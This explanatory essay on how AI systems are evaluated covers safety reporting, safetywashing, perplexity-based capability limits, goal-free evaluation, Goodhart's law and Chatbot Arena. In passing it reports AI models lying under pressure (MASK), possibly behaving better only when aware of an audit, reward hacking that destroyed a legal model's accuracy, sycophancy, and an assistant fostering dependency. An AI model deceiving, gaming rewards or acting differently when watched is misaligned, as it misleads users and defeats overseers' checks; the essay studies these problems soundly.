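Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside studies scored 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers kept only peer-reviewed outside studies and searched for them topic by topic, so a study that ignored bias would not have appeared in the search for bias evaluations, but a developer got a zero for every topic it skipped. The scores also measure detail rather than quality. The differences between topics are probably more informative than the overall gap. The table gives the averages for four large developers' release reports, from a sample of their models.

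| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Energy use and emissions | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
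| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Outsiders cover bias, sensitive content and unequal performance well because they can test a released model for them. They can't work out how much electricity a training run used or what the data labellers earned unless the developer tells them. Only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and almost no outside studies covered it, so very few people measure the burden on these workers.

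Difficulty doesn't explain all the gaps. Across all developers, the average score for energy and emissions fell from 2.0 for the five models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers evidently knew how to report these figures and mostly stopped. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content, by contrast, gets steady attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. The interviews were few and mostly with people in Europe and North America, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

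### Safetywashing

Even a detailed safety score may not show that a model has become safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks largely measured general ability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

To test this, they first collected dozens of models' scores on common capability benchmarks. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for about three quarters of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

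They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares the models' rankings on the two measures and equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both measures except that two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

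The correlation with general capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgements. Knowledge raises scores on both, so this isn't very surprising. The correlation was much lower for measures of bias and resistance to adaptive attacks. It was strongly negative for WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, because more capable models knew more and so scored as less safe. The researchers recommended that benchmark makers report such correlations, and that safety research focus on properties that don't improve with general capability.

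A high correlation is a good reason to doubt that a score measures the success of safety research, but a weaker reason to ignore the score. Correct advice about a drug makes a patient safer whether it results from safety work or from training a larger model. The correlation could also arise because companies that can afford the largest models can afford more safety training. It describes only the models in the sample, so it may change once developers train for the property directly.

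*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, measures honesty separately from accuracy. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for example by telling it to defend a company's false claim. The model loses points for accuracy if its belief is wrong, and for honesty if it contradicts that belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. TruthfulQA would not have revealed this, because it scores lies and mistakes the same way.

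### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

One kind of safety measure, the kind used to limit capability itself, should track capability closely. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on successive thresholds and show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

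Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the text is "my chair leg cracked", with one token per word, and the model gave these words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean, so here it is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

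Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the loss on OpenAI's internal code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7.

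One reason Pachocki gives for using the loss is that it has remained informative, while benchmarks that suited GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Another is that the loss falls before anyone knows which new abilities will follow. For example, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A limit based on the loss could therefore cover dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

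Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures come from 机器之心's account.

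| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes the loss tends to set a lower bound, but not an upper bound, on what a model can do. METR found a related problem in OpenAI's figures. Since early 2026, the loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster than before, but the capability index had not accelerated to match.

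Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily distort the measure once a limit depended on it. Customers don't pay for a low loss, and a developer can make design choices that raise the loss without making the finished product worse. To get a lower score on the capability index, the developer would have to sell a weaker product or misreport the results, and auditors are more likely to catch misreporting.

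The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the reward rather than the intended goal. Kaplan cites scores from automated audits of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. They fall from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four models, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the largest. Ren, Basart and colleagues warned about this kind of correlation between safety and capability. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and it seems the weakest part of the argument.

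Pachocki had already conceded some of this in his essay. He wrote that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and is hard to compare across companies because they use different data. It also has an unknown floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, and near that floor a small fall in the loss could mean a large gain in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Microsoft's AI chief also raised the comparison problem, and that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date.

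The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of how well monitoring works, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is strong evidence that a limit needs at least one measure taken after reinforcement learning. The argument for also measuring the loss is that the index can only reflect abilities that have a benchmark.

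Kaplan's preferred index doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, since Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on it, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup. Still, both measures come from companies that the limits would bind. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a federal law under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models. A regulator could then ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, so developers would no longer have the final say on what is safe enough.

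## The announced goal as the measure of success

People who treat a high benchmark score as a sign that a system is valuable rely on an argument that they rarely write out in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The benchmark's makers have stated its goal clearly enough to test.
2. The score measures how far a system reaches that goal.
3. Reaching the goal is good for the people concerned.
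4. So a high score shows that the system is valuable.

In the furniture shop, the announced goal is the quality of customer service. If "quality" has a testable meaning, agreement with the support agent's replies measures it, and good service benefits the customers and the shop, then System A's 90% is a reason to buy it, provided that 90% is high enough and the system does no other harm. Someone who doubts this conclusion has to say which premise is false.

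Goal-based evaluation means judging something by how far it reaches its stated goals. According to the political scientist Evert Vedung, evaluators of public programmes long thought this choice too obvious to discuss, because they believed they should not set their own criteria and a programme's initial, stated goals seemed the natural alternative. This reasoning is good when the goals come from an elected parliament, but weaker for a benchmark, where deferring to the announced goal means adopting the values of whichever university group or company wrote it.

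A stated goal is also public, so outsiders can hold the makers to it. If GSM8K's makers had not said that it should measure reasoning, critics could not ask whether it does. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a predefined metric removes the ambiguity of human judgement. The Turing test, by contrast, depends on a person's impression of whether a conversation partner is human.

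### Testing the premises

The first premise is often false, since only about 41% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review define their target in a way most researchers would accept. Makers can fix this by narrowing the goal. If the university group announced only that its benchmark measures "agreement with one experienced agent's solutions to 400 emails", the first two premises would be almost trivially true. The argument would then depend on the third, and customers have no particular interest in that agreement. A broad goal such as good service plainly matters to customers but is hard to measure.

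If the second premise is false, there is a measurement gap, meaning that the score does not accurately reflect the benchmark's own goal. According to Nguyen, a high score indicates a more general ability only if the model has not trained on the test items and has learned the intended concept. Image classifiers can fail to learn that concept. In a well-known study, they recognised cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach, so a test set full of pastures would have overstated their ability.

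If the third premise is false, there is a goal gap: the announced goal differs from what stakeholders have an interest in. The goal may be harmful in itself, or it may leave out something important, commonly cost. Vedung pointed out that no criterion of effectiveness includes cost, so a system that reaches the goal for $31 per task is rated no worse than one that reaches it for 30 cents.

A benchmark can have either gap without the other, as four possible benchmarks for the furniture shop show:

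| | Reaching the goal is good for customers | Reaching the goal is bad for customers (goal gap) |
|---|---|---|
| **The score measures the goal** | Goal: tell customers when their parcel will arrive. Score: the share of predicted dates that turn out to be right | Goal: pay out less in refunds. Score: total refunds in the shop's accounts. Software can do well by refusing refunds that the shop owes |
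| **The score does not measure the goal (measurement gap)** | Goal: warn customers about dangerous furniture. Score: the share of replies that contain the word "safety" | Goal: keep customers chatting for pleasure. Score: messages sent, which also counts people repeating a question that the software failed to answer |

The columns refer to customers because a goal gap depends on whose interests count. The shop's owner may be quite happy with lower refunds if customers don't complain to a court.

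Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for medical data in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. They write that reviewers should check construct validity and also ask whether the construct is the ethically appropriate target. They want ethics committees to ask this before looking at a model's accuracy. The order matters because a better measure of a bad goal can make things worse. For example, if the shop tracked refunds more precisely, a developer could train the software to refuse more of them.

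### Predicting cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a measurement gap in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The software's developer, like a benchmark maker, had to turn a goal into a number. The stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but the number used was the patient's predicted medical costs.

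Cost seems a reasonable choice because sicker people generally receive more care, and insurers already record what that care costs. The software also predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, which at the median score were $5,147 and $4,995 a year, respectively. The software did not use race as an input. A developer who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

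Obermeyer and colleagues also checked the scores against health, using diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers list likely reasons, including barriers to care, discrimination and mistrust of doctors. Because Black patients received less care for the same illness, scores that accurately predicted cost understated their needs relative to those of White patients.

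The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

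| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform reasonably well on the first two measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later reported a similar pattern using a different metric. Among high-risk patients, the racial difference disappeared when the target was chronic conditions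 instead of cost. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, so a better target doesn't remove every disparity.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider bias from this mismatch between A and B harder to detect than other kinds. One reason is probably that developers usually test a prediction of A against A rather than B.

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the care programmes aimed at least partly to reduce costs. If that was the real goal, the software measured something close to it, and the sick patients with low bills suffered from a goal gap. Even then, total cost was a doubtful target, since the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some other spending. "Measurement gap" still seems the better description, because the stated goal was to find people with complex needs. But classifying such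 a failure requires first establishing what the goal was, and organisations often have more than one.

### Scriven's case for ignoring the goal

Scriven thought that evaluators could avoid this problem by not asking about goals. In 1972 he proposed goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator judges a programme by all its effects on people's needs, without knowing its stated goals. A screener removes any mention of the goals from documents before the evaluator reads them. If staff start to explain what they are trying to achieve, the evaluator stops them.

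*Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) traces the idea to consumer magazines. Scriven noticed that product testers at *Consumer Reports* don't ask the designers what they intended. They set their own criteria and standards, test the product and compare the results with those standards. The same procedure, applied to schools and social programmes, met with what Vedung calls "stunned disbelief".

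Scriven gave three main reasons for goal-free evaluation. First, an evaluator who knows a programme's goal tends to focus on effects related to it. Second, side effects matter even when they are unintended. Someone who loses her job because of a programme is no better off because its designers did not intend this. Third, Scriven responded to the worry that a goal-free evaluator might miss a programme's successes. He argued in his *Evaluation Thesaurus* that if a programme is reaching its goals, the achievements should show up among its effects, and if they don't, they are irrelevant.

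That last claim is convincing for large, common effects but much less so for rare or delayed ones. Suppose a chatbot's makers aim to stop it from helping poisoners. An evaluator who read a month of ordinary conversations might find no requests about poison, and so could not tell whether the safeguard existed. If she had known the goal, she would have known where to look. In safety work at least, a stated goal is an easy source of hypotheses, and hiding it for the whole evaluation seems wasteful.

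Critics also object that evaluators who ignore the official goals will substitute their own. Scriven replies that the standard comes from the needs of the people affected, which an evaluator can investigate. A nutritionist who says that a child needs iron isn't expressing a personal preference, and other nutritionists can check the claim.

But needs require a standard too. Someone has to decide how much sleep or money is enough, and which needs come first when they conflict. Vedung wanted to escape "the rhetorical bog of goals and needs" altogether, so his version of goal-free evaluation leaves both out. Youker agrees that a separate study of needs is unnecessary, and sets out four steps for the evaluator:

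1. Identify relevant effects to examine, without reference to the goals.
2. Find out what happened.
3. Determine whether the programme could have caused it.
4. Judge how far the effects are positive, negative or neutral.

The fourth step raises the same difficulty again, because an evaluator can't call an effect positive without some standard. Leaving out the needs only makes that standard harder to see. Scriven's version is slower, but it requires the evaluator to name the needs, so others can dispute them.

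Vedung distinguished descriptive from prescriptive valuing. In descriptive valuing, the evaluator adopts values that other people hold. In prescriptive valuing, she argues for particular values, such as justice or clients' needs, whether or not any stakeholder holds them. Goal-based evaluation is descriptive, and Scriven's appeal to needs is prescriptive. However, an evaluator who wants to keep her own values out of the evaluation could adopt those of the customers or the support staff instead of the makers' goals.

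There is little evidence on how well goal-free evaluation works. Youker, Zielinski and colleagues compared it with goal-based evaluation in a case study, and users reported that goal-free evaluation widened the range of outcomes considered, helped develop or align goals, and worked as a supplement to goal-based evaluation. This is only one case, and Youker is the method's most active living advocate, but the claim that it works as a supplement is modest and probably fair.

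Keeping the goal secret from evaluators would be hard in AI, since a benchmark's name often reveals it. Youker describes an easier variant, the goal-dismissive evaluation, in which evaluators may learn the goals but give them no special weight. He suspects it is the most common kind today and considers it closer to what product testers do. Some programs have no publicly stated goal. In 2005, anonymous donors offered to pay for college for graduates of the public schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and refused to say publicly what they hoped to achieve. Evaluators of general-purpose chatbots are often in a similar position, because people use these systems for purposes that no developer announced.

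### One assistant, two evaluations

Suppose a university gives new students an AI assistant to talk to in the evenings. Its developer announces a benchmark whose goal is for students to feel less lonely after a conversation. Students rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 before and after talking to the assistant.

A goal-based evaluator collects ratings from 500 students, and the average falls from 6 to 4. She checks that the students understood the question and answered sincerely, and that the fall is too large to be due to chance. She concludes, correctly, that the assistant does what its developer said it would. There is no measurement gap, because the goal concerns how students feel just after a conversation, which is what they rated.

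A goal-free evaluator doesn't know about the loneliness goal. She considers what first-year students need and decides to look at sleep, friendships, coursework and money. In interviews, many students mention that the assistant cheers them up, so she detects the intended effect, as Scriven would have expected. She also finds that the heaviest users talk to the assistant for two hours most nights, sleep badly and have stopped going to clubs.

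She can't yet conclude that the assistant is to blame, because the students who used it most may already have been withdrawing. But the university had too few places at first and allocated them by lottery. After one term, students who won a place sleep 40 minutes less per night than those who didn't, and have made an average of two close friends, compared with three for the others. Because access was random, the assistant is the likely cause. The evaluator judges that an hour of relief doesn't make up for the lost sleep and friends, and advises the university to stop offering the assistant.

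The students are imaginary, but the mechanism is realistic. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies ideas from psychological testing to AI, warns that a system can describe empathy while producing responses that encourage dependency. A rating taken right after the conversation would not detect this, and might even be higher because of it.

The university should follow the goal-free evaluator's advice. The goal-based result is true and would help an engineer check whether last week's changes made the assistant more comforting, but it doesn't show that students are better off. The goal-free study took a whole term and relied on a lottery that happened to be available, so nobody could repeat it after every update. Changing the goal to "students are less lonely at the end of term, and sleep as well as before" would be a sensible next step. Later goal-based tests could then catch the harm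 the first one missed. Users in Youker, Zielinski and colleagues' case study reported this kind of help with goals.

### Goodhart's law

Besides reporting the loneliness ratings, the developer could train the assistant to lower them further. The training would reinforce whatever lowers the second rating, whether that is good advice, flattery, or asking for the rating just after a joke. The ratings would become a worse measure of loneliness the more the developer trained on them.

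This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that these regularities are real rather than coincidental, but depend on the institutions of their time. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who examined audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*, gave the law its best-known wording, roughly that people spoil a measure by aiming at it.

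*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three reasons why AI benchmark scores increasingly measure optimisation for the benchmark itself: models train on public data that include the test items, developers report results selectively, and they tune models to please the raters. Grok 4.6's much lower score on the tasks that Mercor added to GDPval may be an example. Nguyen's example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

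A model's score can overstate its quality even if nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, and selection alone is enough. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true quality plus a random error, so choosing the highest score favors lucky errors as well as high quality. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores s points above average has an expected true advantage of s × V/(V + E), where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, a version that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average.

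Direct training can have a far larger effect. In a small experiment, *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model whose reward depended only on surface features of its answers. Across three early training checkpoints, the average reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell. After training, accuracy had dropped on all 16 legal tasks, and on nine it was zero, mainly because the model had stopped giving answers in the required format.

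The researchers had also designed a diagnostic score to detect when the model was over-optimising surface features. Before training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards nearly every answer scored about 0.99 and was wrong, so the diagnostic no longer distinguished good answers from bad. A reward based entirely on surface features is an extreme case, and most benchmark scores are more closely tied to correctness. But the diagnostic's failure shows developers that a second measure may miss problems if it resembles the first.

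Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the problem is unavoidable for general-purpose AI. A trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because it has limited capacity, learns from a finite sample and stops training before reaching the optimum. The objective is also only an approximation of what the developer wants. Drawing on recent mathematical results, they argue that under strong optimisation such gaps can cause further gains on the objective to reduce what the developer cares about. Since nobody can locate in advance the point where this starts, they call for a limit on optimisation.

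The gaps they describe exist. Their claim that the harmful outcome is plausibly the default is harder to accept, because developers have so far trained on many imperfect measures and produced more useful models. That record doesn't settle the matter, because their argument concerns stronger optimisation than today's. In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe research that tries to distinguish when optimising a stand-in helps the intended goal from when it does harm. Until that work is further along, a developer's best protection is probably to check the model regularly against a measure that isn't used in training and rests on different evidence.

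Goodhart himself has studied how to build measures that are harder to game. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who alter their data, at some cost, to get a better prediction. The same reasoning applies to a developer who pads replies with features that a judge likes. If the judge gives a feature a weight of w, adding an amount m of it raises the score by wm and takes effort equivalent to cm²/2 points, where c is a constant. The developer's net gain is largest when m = w/c, which inflates the score by w²/c. Inflation therefore grows with the square of the weight. If c is 1, one feature with a weight of 4 inflates the score by 16 points, while two features with weights of 2 inflate it by 8 in total.

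A judge who expects manipulation should therefore avoid large weights, as ridge regression, a standard statistical method, already does. Hennessy and Goodhart add that the usual methods are inappropriate if the cost of manipulation depends on the percentage change, so the designer needs to know something about how people will game the measure.

Such precautions narrow the measurement gap, but they would not have protected the students. Their original ratings were accurate, but the goal left out their sleep and their friends.

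## What the people who deploy and use AI want measured

An evaluator who suspects that a benchmark's goal leaves something out can ask the people who will work with the system. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary railway company with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job controlling rail operations. People at the company ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether recruiters will rely on it too much and lose their skills. They also ask whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers, and who benefits while others take on new risks. Nobody could answer these questions from a public score for ranking accuracy.

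The table extends the example to six groups of stakeholders.

| Stakeholder | In the railway example | What they need to know that a public score omits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm that sells the software | Which applicants it misjudges, and whether an update has made old cases worse |
| Buyer | Senior managers | The full cost, including staff time for checking, and accuracy on the railway's own applicants |
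| Operator | The personnel department | Whether the same application gets the same rank twice, how bad the worst errors are, and who answers for them |
| End user | Recruiters | When to distrust a ranking, and how long they will wait for it |
| Regulator | Equality and rail-safety authorities | Whether some groups do worse, and whether records show how the company reached a decision |
| Affected third party | Applicants and passengers | Whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation, and whether the new controllers are competent |

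A benchmark's makers could easily publish some of this, such as cost and delay. They can't measure fit with local data, because no public test contains this railway's applicants. Even a test on the company's own files wouldn't show how recruiters use the software's ranking. If recruiters only have time to interview the top ten, a strong applicant ranked eleventh gets no interview, even though the ranking is almost right.

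### Cost, delay and rank

Researchers knew about part of this problem before chatbots became popular. Leaderboards rank models by score, and in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) analysed them in terms of utility, the economic term for the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treated the leaderboard itself as a consumer so that they could compare its "utility" with that of people who build language software, an approach they admitted was unorthodox.

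A gain in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it raises a model's rank. Practitioners benefit from any gain in accuracy, and they also care about size, speed, energy use, fairness and how well the model handles unfamiliar text. Suppose two simple methods reach 78% and 81% on a task and the best large model reaches 92%. A small model that reaches 85% might be ideal for a phone app, but researchers have little reason to build it because it would not top the leaderboard. In an extreme case, GPT-3 had the best results on several tasks in 2020, but many practitioners got no benefit from it because OpenAI restricted access.

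Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to require figures for cost, speed and energy use, so that readers could weight them and make their own rankings. Some newer benchmarks, such as AA-Briefcase, publish the cost per task.

Delay and cost matter much more to some teams than to others. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents and surveyed the makers of 86 deployed systems. In the survey, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer. Many agents work in the background and still finish long before a person would. Only five of the 20 teams interviewed, including makers of voice agents, needed answers in real time. Teams considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers whose work it supported.

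Constellation Research's *Here's what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* reports that buyers were more worried about cost by mid-2026, and describes "sticker shock" at their bills for AI use. Both findings can be true, because an agent that saves a doctor an hour is worth almost any current price, but a company that gives agents to all its staff will also pay for many tasks that save very little.

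### Consistency and severe errors

A public score usually doesn't show how a system's mistakes are distributed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure this. To test consistency, they run each task several times and calculate the share of successful runs, p. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks.

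Suppose Systems C and D each solve 80% of the furniture shop's emails. System C always solves the same emails and always fails on the others, so p is either 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. System D has an 80% chance of solving each email, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The head of support can learn which emails System C can't handle and give them to staff, but she would have to check every reply from System D.

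Rabanser and colleagues also weight violations of an operator's rules by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. Software that leaks a customer's bank details in 1% of tasks (severity 1) scores 0.99, the same as software that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks (severity 0.25), though no sensible operator would treat them alike. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average. An operator should look at frequency and severity separately, which their method allows.

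In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The tests predate the current models, so the gap may have changed since. Reliability mattered to the practitioners Pan and colleagues surveyed. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose technical performance, which included reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

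### What practitioners do with public scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. The interviewees included doctoral students, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

The researchers and the people in product and policy roles all used scores to compare models. A better score was usually enough for the researchers, one of whom explained that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. The people in product and policy roles also needed to know whether a model was good enough in absolute terms. An engineer who builds benchmarks for industry gave the example of models that score between 70% and 80% on a legal test. Without human scores for comparison, a law firm can't tell whether to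 rely on these models or wait for one that scores 95%.

Low scores had more influence than high ones. Engineers looked for a mistake when a score dropped suddenly, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A high score did not qualify a model for release. However, a software developer said he had never seen anyone launch or not launch a product because of a benchmark, so the evidence that a low score can block a release is mixed.

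Participants complained mainly that public tests had little to do with the intended use. A scientist who tested safety features needed to measure compliance with his company's policy, which no public benchmark covers. A senior engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health. Several participants built private tests, and people in all three fields also wanted humans to try the models.

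Nineteen interviews, mostly with men recruited through contacts, referrals and social media, can't show how common these views are, but later surveys are consistent with them. Of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' study, 15 evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Building a suitable test can take months, and the evidence it needs may arrive late. For example, a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed.

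Some companies don't yet know what they want to measure. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies linked to a start-up accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 17 had little confidence in their own evaluations.

Corporate buyers may also care about things that no capability benchmark measures. In a survey described in a Fortune commentary (2026), buyers wanted tools that connect to the software they already have, rather than smarter models. In a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered in eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, 65% preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, integration and simpler purchasing. The firm invests in AI companies, but the preference is plausible. Simpler purchasing, however, benefits the purchasing department more than the staff who will use the tool.

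### Preferences as a standard

The argument for judging AI by people's preferences is that people know their own situation. A recruiter knows which part of her day the software slows down, and a vendor's test designer probably doesn't. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that no single ranking can satisfy every practitioner, because each uses models differently. An evaluator who overrides people's preferences may also substitute her own, as critics of goal-free evaluation feared.

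Evaluators can learn what people prefer by asking them, for example, how much they would pay to cut a delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or by observing which models they choose. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that people may make these choices without complete information, which is the most common objection to relying on preferences. For instance, a patient can see that an answer about a drug is clear and friendly, but not that the dose is wrong.

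The product can also shape what people prefer. A recruiter who has relied on rankings for two years may want to keep them because she is out of practice at reading applications. Many users are aware of such risks. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its Claude models in 159 countries. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*, 27% worried most about AI errors, and about 16% worried that AI could weaken critical thinking. A user with the second worry may still give a thumbs-up to every essay the chatbot writes for her.

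Finally, what users prefer may harm other people. Recruiters might love a tool that halves their reading by rejecting every applicant with a career gap, but those applicants don't get to rate it.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' preferences. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry uses the votes to estimate a strength, π, for each model. The probability that model i beats model j is π_i/(π_i + π_j), so a model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in 75% of their contests. On the site's score scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

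Visitors ask new questions every day, some about uses that no benchmark maker thought of. This should make the test hard to memorise, though people repeat questions more often than one might expect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3% of the requests in a December 2024 sample appeared again, word for word, in January.

Their main criticism, based on data from 2 million contests, is that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The top score then partly reflects luck, which is the selection effect that Manheim and Garrabrant described. To demonstrate it, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

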